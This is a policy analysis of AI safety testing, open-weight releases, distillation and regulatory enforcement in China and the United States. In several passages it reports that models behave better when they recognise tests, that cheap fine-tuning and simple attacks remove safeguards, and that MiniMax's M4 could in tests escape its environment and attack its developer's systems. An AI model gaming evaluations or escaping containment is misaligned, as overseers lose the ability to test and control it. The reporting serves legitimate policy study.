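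Real testers use similar methods and would often miss the same things, so these probabilities exaggerate the difference. Bova, Di Stefano and Han also name competition between developers as a cause of weak testing. Competition can prevent the build-up of resources needed for good tests, or discourage developers from acting on the results.

### What happened at New York's inspection stations

The best evidence on competing testers comes from car emissions tests. Most American states that require these tests license private garages to run them. The garages also want to sell car owners repairs, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year, and an owner can go elsewhere next time. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied how this affected about 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010.

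The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's mileage, age, make and model, and for area and year.

On average, 93 per cent of cars passed. One more rival nearby raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, so just over one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed now passed. The first rival had about three times as much effect. Pass rates kept rising until at least the fifth rival, although each one added less than the one before.

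Stations may cluster in places where cars are in better condition, so the researchers looked for signs that competition itself was responsible. Some stations inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The researchers also used a rule change that made cheating harder on cars from the 2001 model year onwards.

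| Cars or stations | Effect of one more nearby rival on the pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Cars from before the 2001 model year, easier to cheat on | 0.25 |
| Cars from the 2001 model year onwards | about 0 |
| Established stations | 0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | 0.29 |

The difference between older and newer cars is strong evidence of cheating, because a legitimate cause of higher pass rates should affect both. New stations reacted about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they needed customers and could not attract them with low prices.

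Competition still accounted for only a small part of the fraudulent passes. Earlier studies, mostly of an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. New York inspected every station at least once in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences that year. These checks may have limited the effect of competition but did not remove it.

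### How far AI testing resembles car testing

The stations in this study correspond to AI testers, and the car owners to developers. The study therefore shows what happens when testers compete for customers, but not what happens when the number of developers grows. A crowded AI market might attract more testers, but a dozen developers could also all use the same one.

The comparison fits best when a developer chooses its tester, pays for the work and can take its business elsewhere, as when it hires an outside agency for its filing assessment or buys advice from Yongxin Zhicheng. CAICT also needs companies to volunteer for testing, even if they pay no fee, and anonymous results are one way to reassure them. A new testing body may be especially tempted to be lenient, although one with secure state funding needs customers less than a new garage does.

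The comparison fits the filing test less well. A developer cannot shop around for a lower pass rate, because TC260 sets the same one for everybody. An agency might still apply it generously, but officials can put their own questions to the model. Shopping around also doesn't help with the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Artificial Analysis, which can publish a bad result without the developer's permission.

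Unlike car owners, who usually want only a certificate, AI developers may want one that customers believe, because a company that has spent heavily on safety gains little from a test that everyone passes. But credit ratings suggest that demand for credible certificates may not be enough to keep testers strict. Bond issuers pay for the ratings that investors use, and Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

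Having one official test does not prevent cheating either. Volkswagen's cars could detect a laboratory test and run differently during it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research comparing carmakers' emissions with the competition they faced, measured by each company's market share and the number of similar cars available to buyers. The researchers found that fiercer competition led to more cheating.

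This is closer to the position of Chinese developers, because it concerns the companies whose products are tested. It suggests that near parity makes cheating more tempting even when nobody can choose the tester. AI models sometimes behave better during tests even if their developers never intended it.

These tests may become more uniform. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. If the group turned some of these two organizations' voluntary tests into a national standard, developers would have less room to choose between tests, but one fixed set of questions would also be easier to train for.

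### American developers choose their testers too

The leading American developers write many of their own safety tests and decide what to publish about the results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company writes its own. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

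Federal testing is largely voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House still had not published it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

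On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It includes independent audits and internal controls, but Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but they have set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

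This arrangement has the same weakness as New York's, because each company hires its own auditor. Having few developers could make the problem worse. An auditor with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left, whereas an auditor with ten would lose a tenth. More developers could give auditors more independence, unless they also attracted so many auditors that the auditors had to compete by being lenient.

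The American government can test many Chinese models more easily than American ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and dated its report 22 days after the model's release. It tested the American models in the same report with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full abilities. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the companies' help. A company that refused could make such a test much less informative.

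CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and its independence from the White House is in doubt. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and a White House office recently asked the center's staff to report informally to that office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones has a reason to publicise Chinese failures and play down American ones. CAISI's July report made such selective reporting harder by giving results for both countries' models on the same tests, including some that only CAISI can run.

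## Why do Chinese developers release model weights, and what follows for safety?

Z.ai spends more than twice its revenue on research and development, yet it lets anyone download the resulting models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also give models away. Releasing models this way makes more commercial sense when a developer has many competitors than when it has none.

### What a developer gains

If a developer without close rivals released its weights, other companies could host the model and undercut it. A developer with ten close rivals has less to lose, because customers can already get similar models elsewhere, so it could not charge much even if it kept its weights private.

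The first thing a developer gains from releasing weights is attention. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's R1 changed management's mind, according to Li Zixuan, a product director at the company. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li said that openness can make a company famous and that some of the fame turns into paid business. Li also said that Americans would not accept online access provided by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market.

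Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that attention also brings investors and staff. Webster adds that Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve all their users while training the next model. Open weights let some of those users run the model on machines the start-ups don't have to supply.

Free weights can still lead to sales, because running a large model is expensive. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026), which is far more than a household computer has, so most users pay someone else to run it. A company that builds its products on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's computers, and Alibaba and Moonshot now seek a share of the revenue when other companies host their largest models.

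A widely used model can also become a technical standard. People have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Engineers who know one family of models are slower to switch to another. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to published models, which reduces dependence on Nvidia's software. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

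Finally, a free model limits what competitors can charge for a similar one. This hurts a company that sells only models more than one that also sells computing. American companies have similar interests. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, according to *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, Xinhua. None of the three earns most of its money from selling access to models.

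### Helping rivals catch up

Many of the first Chinese developers built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A newcomer can copy a published model's design, continue training from its weights, or use its answers as training data. Publishing weights therefore helps keep developers closely matched, which in turn encourages them to publish.

However, access to a leading developer's weights doesn't always let rivals catch up. Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online on 27 July 2026 and was still well ahead of the other Chinese open-weight developers in October. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A rival with too few chips may be unable to train a model that large even if it knows exactly how.

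Some developers don't release the weights of their best models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It owns the country's most popular chatbot, so it has little need for the publicity that releasing weights brings. Alibaba has changed course several times. It kept Qwen 3 Max and the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, and Qwen 3.7 was closed too, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Alibaba then released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max.

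Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who cared more about revenue from online access. Webster also thinks Alibaba closed the models for business reasons. Alibaba's closed models led the Chinese rankings in the spring, and it began releasing weights again around the time Moonshot overtook it. That timing fits a business motive, since a developer with a lead has an advantage to protect. But Moonshot published K3's weights while it was in first place, so leading does not always make a developer close its models.

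### What happens after the download

A developer cannot recall weights once it has released them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. It can quickly fix a dangerous fault in a hosted chatbot or switch the service off, but old copies of an open-weight model keep working, which makes a mistake in testing much more serious. Such mistakes are also becoming more likely, because models now recognise more often when they are being tested, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

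Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo this. In a 2023 experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Guardrails that run outside the model are even easier to remove, because the user can leave them out. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied heavily on such guardrails in Concordia AI's tests.

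The developer also can't monitor how people use the model on their own systems. A company that hosts a model can notice an account that repeatedly asks for break-in tools and suspend it, but Z.ai can't see what someone does with GLM-5.3 on a rented server.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Part of the difference comes from protections that only a hosted service can enforce, so a developer that releases its weights cannot apply them to copies that other people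 run.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale. Webster also stresses that an attacker needs skill and resources as well as a model. Cost limits the number of attackers, but a criminal group can rent a server with 217 gigabytes of memory, and models that find and exploit flaws by themselves reduce the need for skill.

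### What outsiders can do with the weights

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent, and they can also study its internal workings. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gives outside inspection as one of its reasons for openness. Such inspection is a considerable benefit in a market where developers disclose little, and Chinese law does not provide a substitute for it.

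Outsiders can also fix a model and share the fix. If a university finds a weakness in Qwen and releases a corrected version, hospitals and banks can use that version immediately, and other developers can copy the method. The fix won't stop criminals, who will keep using the old version.

The same hacking skill also helps people who defend software. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 together with OpenVuln, a service that searches code for flaws, as ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported. Defenders can also use closed models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a small company that Anthropic did not select had to wait, while anyone can download GLM-5.3.

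### If every developer published everything

Another possible benefit of openness is that it makes racing pointless. In Gan's race model, if every developer immediately publishes each finding about making models more capable, they all slow down to the pace that a common rule would set.

One reason is that no developer can get ahead of the others, because a finding reaches them all at the same moment. It helps them all succeed sooner by the same amount, so each developer's chance of winning the prize stays the same. With three developers, removing the contest to get ahead would by itself lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent.

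The second reason is that each developer now takes full account of the danger it creates. Suppose one of three developers does enough extra research to finish a month earlier. If it keeps the findings private, it gains the whole month but adds only a third of the danger that would arise if all three did the same. If it publishes, all three work from one shared stock of findings, and the same research moves each of them forward by only a third of a month. The added danger is the same as before, but the developer gains only a third as much time, so the ratio of time gained to danger added is the same for the developer as for the whole industry.

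In the formula for the hurdle, the cost of waiting falls from Nr to r. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 12 per cent to 6 per cent, the same as under the common rule.

The result covers only the danger that developers lose control of AI, not the danger from criminals who download a model. Gan also assumes that research is free, counting only its effect on timing and danger. In practice, developers have to pay for training, and if rivals could use every finding immediately, some would leave the research to others. That might slow development further, but it could also leave nobody able to afford safety research.

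### Why real releases fall short

Gan lists three differences between this ideal and actual practice: delay, private research and foreign rivals.

Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and Z.ai uploaded GLM-5.3's after 14 days. In Gan's contest, a two-week head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by only about 3.5 per cent. The delay before launch is longer, and a developer that uses a new training method privately for three months before launching the resulting model gains a much larger advantage.

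Developers also keep much of their research private when they release a model's weights. The weights don't include the training data, the failed experiments or the next model, which may already be in training. In Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, Landay thinks that open weights let people run a model, but that building something new on top of it takes more than the weights, and that almost no American or Chinese developer provides what is needed.

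Finally, Gan's model doesn't account for foreign rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which can use whatever DeepSeek publishes without publishing their own methods in return. The same problem exists within China, where ByteDance can learn from its open competitors while keeping Doubao closed. When only some developers publish, the others can still get ahead, so the contest continues.

People at the open companies evidently still feel that they are in a race. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a September post that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone. Liu added that slowing down would be useless because other companies would build the same models anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). This is one person's view, but complete publication is supposed to remove this reasoning.

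### Holding back in 2026

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights and gave only trusted partners access. The company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August.

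Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights. A month after the release, Anthropic's researchers published results showing that they had easily got past the safeguards, which suggests that the training achieved little. Delaying the release did give the partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the model.

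Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less capable of hacking, after a joint American and British government analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Concordia AI reported the change in October. For an open-weight model, this is more promising than training it to refuse, because an attacker who removes the refusals is still left with a model that is worse at hacking. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who can download GLM-5.3 instead.

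DeepSeek's policy of 3 December goes further by no longer treating approval to offer a model online as approval to release its weights. This makes sense because a developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but can't withdraw weights it has already released.

### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on computers abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This distinction also makes sense for safety, because a provider can monitor and block the users of an online service. The commerce ministry said it was concerned about misuse, including AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.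 It also wants to keep valuable technology from competitors.

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that China's draft controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. A good coding model can do both, so the effect on open weights depends on how officials apply these categories. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the controls would not cover GLM-5.3, whose weights could not be recalled in any case.

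Most open releases would probably continue, because the draft offers them automatic licences. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Concordia AI concluded that the controls are "not the end of open weight". An automatic licence does not make a model safer, but it gives officials advance notice of what is leaving the country. Filing does not give them such notice for services offered overseas.

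Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers: basic models would need a simple filing, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle not be released openly. Huang Li would bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. That last category would have included GLM-5.3.

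The Chinese government has reasons to hesitate before restricting open-weight releases. Banks, ministries and the army can run an open-weight model offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut them off. Webster adds that Chinese officials may expect American developers, who are several months ahead, to meet new dangers first. If the Americans disclosed those dangers promptly, the officials would have time to stop a Chinese release.

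### Copying a model without its weights

Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model, because a competitor can ask it many questions and train another model on the answers, a process called *distillation*. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

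*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts imply that distillation shortens the leader's advantage, as open weights do, but without the leader's consent.

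Proposed American responses include sanctions and tighter export controls. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that tighter controls would backfire, because companies short of resources depend more on the Chinese government and follow its priorities more closely.

Distillation can copy a model's skill without its safety behavior. A developer that wants a better coding model will collect an American model's answers to coding questions. If the American model refuses to write malware, the refusal doesn't help improve coding, so the developer has a reason to delete it from the training data. Distillation also cannot copy the filters around the American model. A developer that wanted a safer model could collect refusals on purpose and use them as cheap safety training.

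Some traits can pass from one model to another through training text that doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. But this happened only when both models started from the same base model or a very similar one. If a Chinese developer trains its own base model, the resulting model is therefore unlikely to inherit an American model's caution this way.

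CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was far easier to jailbreak than the American models, which is consistent with caution being lost when one model is trained on another's answers. If DeepSeek did train R1-0528 on American models' answers, little of those models' resistance to jailbreaking carried over. But outsiders don't know how much of its training data came from American models, or whether DeepSeek removed the refusals from that data or never collected any.

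## Does a crowded market strengthen or weaken the regulator?

A regulator has *leverage* over a developer if it can change what the developer does by threatening a delay, a penalty or removal from the market. The threat works only if the developer expects the regulator to discover a breach and then carry out the threat. Having many developers of similar ability makes it easier to convince a developer that the regulator would carry out the threat, but harder to convince it that a breach would be discovered.

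### Easy to replace, hard to watch

When a regulator shuts down a chatbot, it hurts the chatbot's users as well as its developer. Suppose a chatbot is worth 100 yuan a year to a typical user. If the next-best chatbot is worth 95 yuan, that user loses 5 yuan a year in a shutdown, but if the next-best is worth 60, the user loses 40. When chatbots are closely matched, a shutdown is therefore easier for the state to order, but worse for the developer, whose users may never come back.

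This applies to most of China's dozen developers but not to the largest. ByteDance's share of paid access is so large that its rivals might not have enough computers to take over its work, even if their models were just as good. A threat to close StepFun would be easier to believe than a threat to close ByteDance's Doubao, which has hundreds of millions of users. Officials could more plausibly threaten ByteDance with the suspension of one feature or a month-long block on new downloads.

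A regulator's threat can also be credible without a crowded market. During a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities halted Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). Both companies were among the hardest in China to replace.

A crowded market makes breaches harder to discover, because the regulator has to spread its inspections more thinly. Suppose it can carry out 50 deep inspections a year. With five developers, it could inspect each one ten times. But China had 988 filed generative AI services at the end of June 2026, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Fifty inspections would cover about 5 per cent of them, so each service would be inspected about once every 20 years. By the end of October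 the total had risen to 1,245, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the same 50 inspections would cover only 4 per cent.

The table also assumes, using invented figures, that skipping some safety work saves a firm 1 million yuan a year and that each inspection has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the omission. The last column shows how large the penalty must be to cancel the expected gain.

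| Group the regulator inspects | Inspections each per year | Chance of discovery in a year (per cent) | Penalty needed (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 10 | 97 | 1.0 |
| 12 developers | 4 | 76 | 1.3 |
| 988 services | 0.05 | 1.5 | 66 |
| 1,245 services | 0.04 | 1.2 | 83 |

These penalties would be large enough only if the regulator punished every breach it discovered. If it punished only half of them, the penalties would have to be twice as large. Many small companies could not pay 66 million yuan, so a fine would not deter them, although the threat of closure might.

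### Watching fewer firms

A regulator can watch twelve developers closely, but the hundreds of smaller services in this example are harder to oversee. A regulator worried about severe risks can skip the tutoring apps and inspect only the strongest models. If it inspects each developer four times a year, and each releases a new version every four to six weeks, inspectors would see roughly a third to a half of all versions.

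They would have to demand records or run their own tests, because Chinese developers publish so few safety results.

A regulator can act on the smaller services through companies that many of them depend on. Huawei has added checks for filing and labelling to its app store, according to 第一财经's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the app stores of Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo have also tightened their rules for developers, including by rechecking apps already on sale.

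Even fewer companies control cloud access to models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu dominate paid access, so a rule about which models they may host would affect most of that market, but not banks and ministries that run models on their own machines.

Officials could use control over chips to discover a powerful model before anyone outside the company has used it, because training such a model takes a great deal of computing power for weeks or months. If data centres had to report every customer who used more than a set amount, officials would learn about models that a developer uses only internally, which filing does not cover.

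But an app store can check a filing number far more easily than it can check whether a model can break into a company's network. Some of these gatekeepers also compete with the companies they would be checking. Xiaomi trains its own models and runs an app store, and Alibaba and ByteDance rent computers to rival developers.

Rivals can also help a regulator by reporting one another. In 2026 the CAC opened a special channel for complaints about AI applications. The more competitors a developer has, the more companies are watching for an unfiled app or a missing label, though none of them can see whether the developer shortened its internal tests.

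### What Chinese authorities have punished

A delayed filing is probably the most common penalty, because a new service cannot open to the public until the CAC approves it. The refusal rate is hard to judge from the CAC's notices, which list the services that completed filing but not the number refused. A company whose model fails can presumably fix it and try again.

Enforcement against services already on the market has become much more active. The CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026, and failure to file or register was among its first targets. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and removed nine open-source datasets. The two registers had 1,586 entries at the time, so most of those products must have been unlisted.

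A company can break the rules even if it uses an approved model. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, Zhu and Lü (2026) describe a company that added a filed model to its product and assumed that it needed no approval of its own. Local officials told the company to complete the procedure. The two lawyers add that there is no public rule on how much a company may retrain a filed model before it has to file the result as a new one.

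The campaign's next phase dealt with false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua reported that by early September officials had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

Formal penalties under the generative AI rules seem to be much rarer. In late 2025 Shanghai's regulator had local app stores remove 54 apps and re-inspected 26 websites that it had earlier told to remove features. It then penalised three websites that refused to make changes, its first use of the 2023 measures for this purpose, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. Five first-time offenders had to remove features but were not penalised. A regulator with too few inspectors can save effort by correcting most companies informally and punishing the few that resist.

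The CAC has sanctioned large developers too. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, among those the CAC sanctioned for breaking the labelling rules.

The police inspect AI companies too. On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results of nationwide inspections of filed and registered services. 每经网's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026) reported the bureau's warning that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. The bureau found that most operators still concentrated their protective resources on stopping models from producing forbidden content, and lacked verifiable control over their outputs and data. This is what one would expect when companies' main official test is about such content.

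Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that more than 60 per cent of the inspected companies had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data. More than 200 services had not carried out the cybersecurity protections required by law. The bureau did not give the number of companies inspected, but 200 services alone are about 9 per cent of the 2,200 entries on the two registers at the end of October. The police therefore reached a larger share than the 50 inspections in the example would, though probably in less depth.

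InternetUA's *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту у понад 60% перевірених фірм* (2026) reported that the bureau also criticised a leading model developer for failing to check the qualifications and training of the outside workers who label its data. The bureau withheld the company's name, so customers cannot add to the official penalty by switching to a competitor, as they otherwise could in a crowded market.

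### Three platforms and one deadline

The CAC got its quickest response from the largest companies when it introduced a new rule. On 10 April 2026, it and four other agencies issued regulations for AI companions and other services that offer continuous emotional interaction. The regulations were to take effect on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew its user-created agents, many of which play a character, on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen shut theirs down on the day the regulations took effect.

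Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, gave two reasons in 每经网's *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (2026) why companies preferred to close the whole feature rather than risk a violation. Compliance would be expensive, and nobody could be sure how much emotion makes an interaction "emotional".

The feature may also have been easy to give up. Doubao's notice mentioned only a "product adjustment". An industry commentator quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought the platforms might also be cutting investment in a business with limited commercial prospects.

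The shared deadline probably helped. If the CAC had ordered only Tencent to withdraw, Tencent's users could have moved to Doubao. Because the regulations covered every platform, each of the three companies could expect the other two to face the same burden. Smaller companies that accepted the regulations could still compete for the abandoned users, and at least one may be trying to. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, one offers humanlike interaction.

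### Severe risks

There does not appear to be a public case of Chinese authorities stopping a major developer's model because it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or might escape human control. Known penalties concern content, labels, personal data, ordinary cybersecurity and missing paperwork.

Developers have held back dangerous abilities, but they presented this as their own decision. In December MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company's tests showed M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. The tests also showed that it could combine several software flaws to escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them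 only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

Officials may have privately influenced such decisions. Private pressure can work well on a company that depends on official goodwill, but other developers learn little from it. They would know what to avoid if a competitor lost its filing over a hacking tool, but when they see a voluntary restriction, they cannot tell whether they would have to restrict their own models in the same way.

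### Too many agencies and too few testers

At least half a dozen Chinese agencies have some authority over AI. The CAC handles online content and algorithms, and the Ministry of Public Security handles cybercrime and network security. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for industrial policy and technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates investment and data centres. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single agency both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority across all these areas.

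The people who know most about testing AI models work mainly outside the regulator, at institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which cannot order a company to stop. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of such institutes and does not test models itself. Asia Society also doubts that these institutes have the links to the police and security services needed to test models under classified conditions.

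The number of developers to inspect matters more for severe risks than for content. An inspector can judge a forbidden answer in minutes, but may need weeks, specialist tools and a simulated network to judge a model's hacking ability. If an inspection for hacking ability cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, a budget for 50 ordinary inspections would pay for only five, too few to cover the twelve leading developers.

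Overlapping agencies can still be useful. The police found faults in services that had already completed the CAC's procedures. But a developer that receives different instructions from several agencies may follow the agency that can hurt it most, which for now is likely to be the one focused on content.

### Local champions

Local governments take part in enforcement but also want local companies to succeed. A city may help vet a company's model and also reward the company for getting it filed. Liaoning province has set a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. An official there who closed a promising AI company would make that target harder to reach.

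This weakens the argument that a developer in a crowded market is easy to replace. If one of twelve developers closed, the country would still have eleven, but that developer's home city might lose its only one. The central CAC can overrule a lenient city because it makes the final decision on filings, but it relies on local offices for most inspections, and they don't all work the same way. In the 2026 campaign, Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of banned material, while Shanghai pressed them to carry out internal audits.

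Zhejiang's treatment of DeepSeek shows how much control a province can have over a company it values. According to reports cited by Singer and Sheehan, provincial authorities screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to possible state secrets. These measures kept the company's knowledge and people in China. The same authorities could in principle demand safety tests, but they seem to have prioritized protecting DeepSeek.

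### When the government feels behind

Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in Chinese AI policy. The leadership tightens control when it considers the country technologically strong and loosens control when it considers the country weak. A government that badly needs economic growth is also less willing to burden a promising industry.

The generative AI rules of 2023 are the clearest example of loosening. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, when Chinese companies had nothing comparable and the economy was in trouble. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required all training data and outputs to be true, accurate, objective and diverse. No developer could have met this standard. Scholars held meetings and published proposed changes, and large companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar ones. The final version in July included many of these changes. The NDRC, whose main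 concern is the economy, was the second of seven bodies to sign it, after the CAC.

In the title of an analysis from that period, the law professor Zhang Linghan called failure to develop the greatest threat to security. If officials accept this, they may tolerate the loss of one developer, but a rule that slows all twelve would look to them like it helps the United States. Having many developers therefore makes it easier to punish one company but not to restrain the industry.

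The rules on humanlike AI also became easier for industry after the draft. The draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules require "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026). But the rules also became stricter about children by banning virtual partners for minors, so the CAC did not simply give way to the companies.

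### A few large firms in the United States

An American regulator has few leading developers to watch. Vipra and Korinek report an argument from AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. The American government appears to have built closer testing relationships with developers than China has. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate advanced models. Since April 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

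These arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers of the most capable models can choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for a classified test of the models' hacking ability.

The companies also know far more about their models than officials do. Most people who have built frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, which makes independent experts hard to hire. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. A country with more developers would have more former employees to choose from, though they too might favour their old employers.

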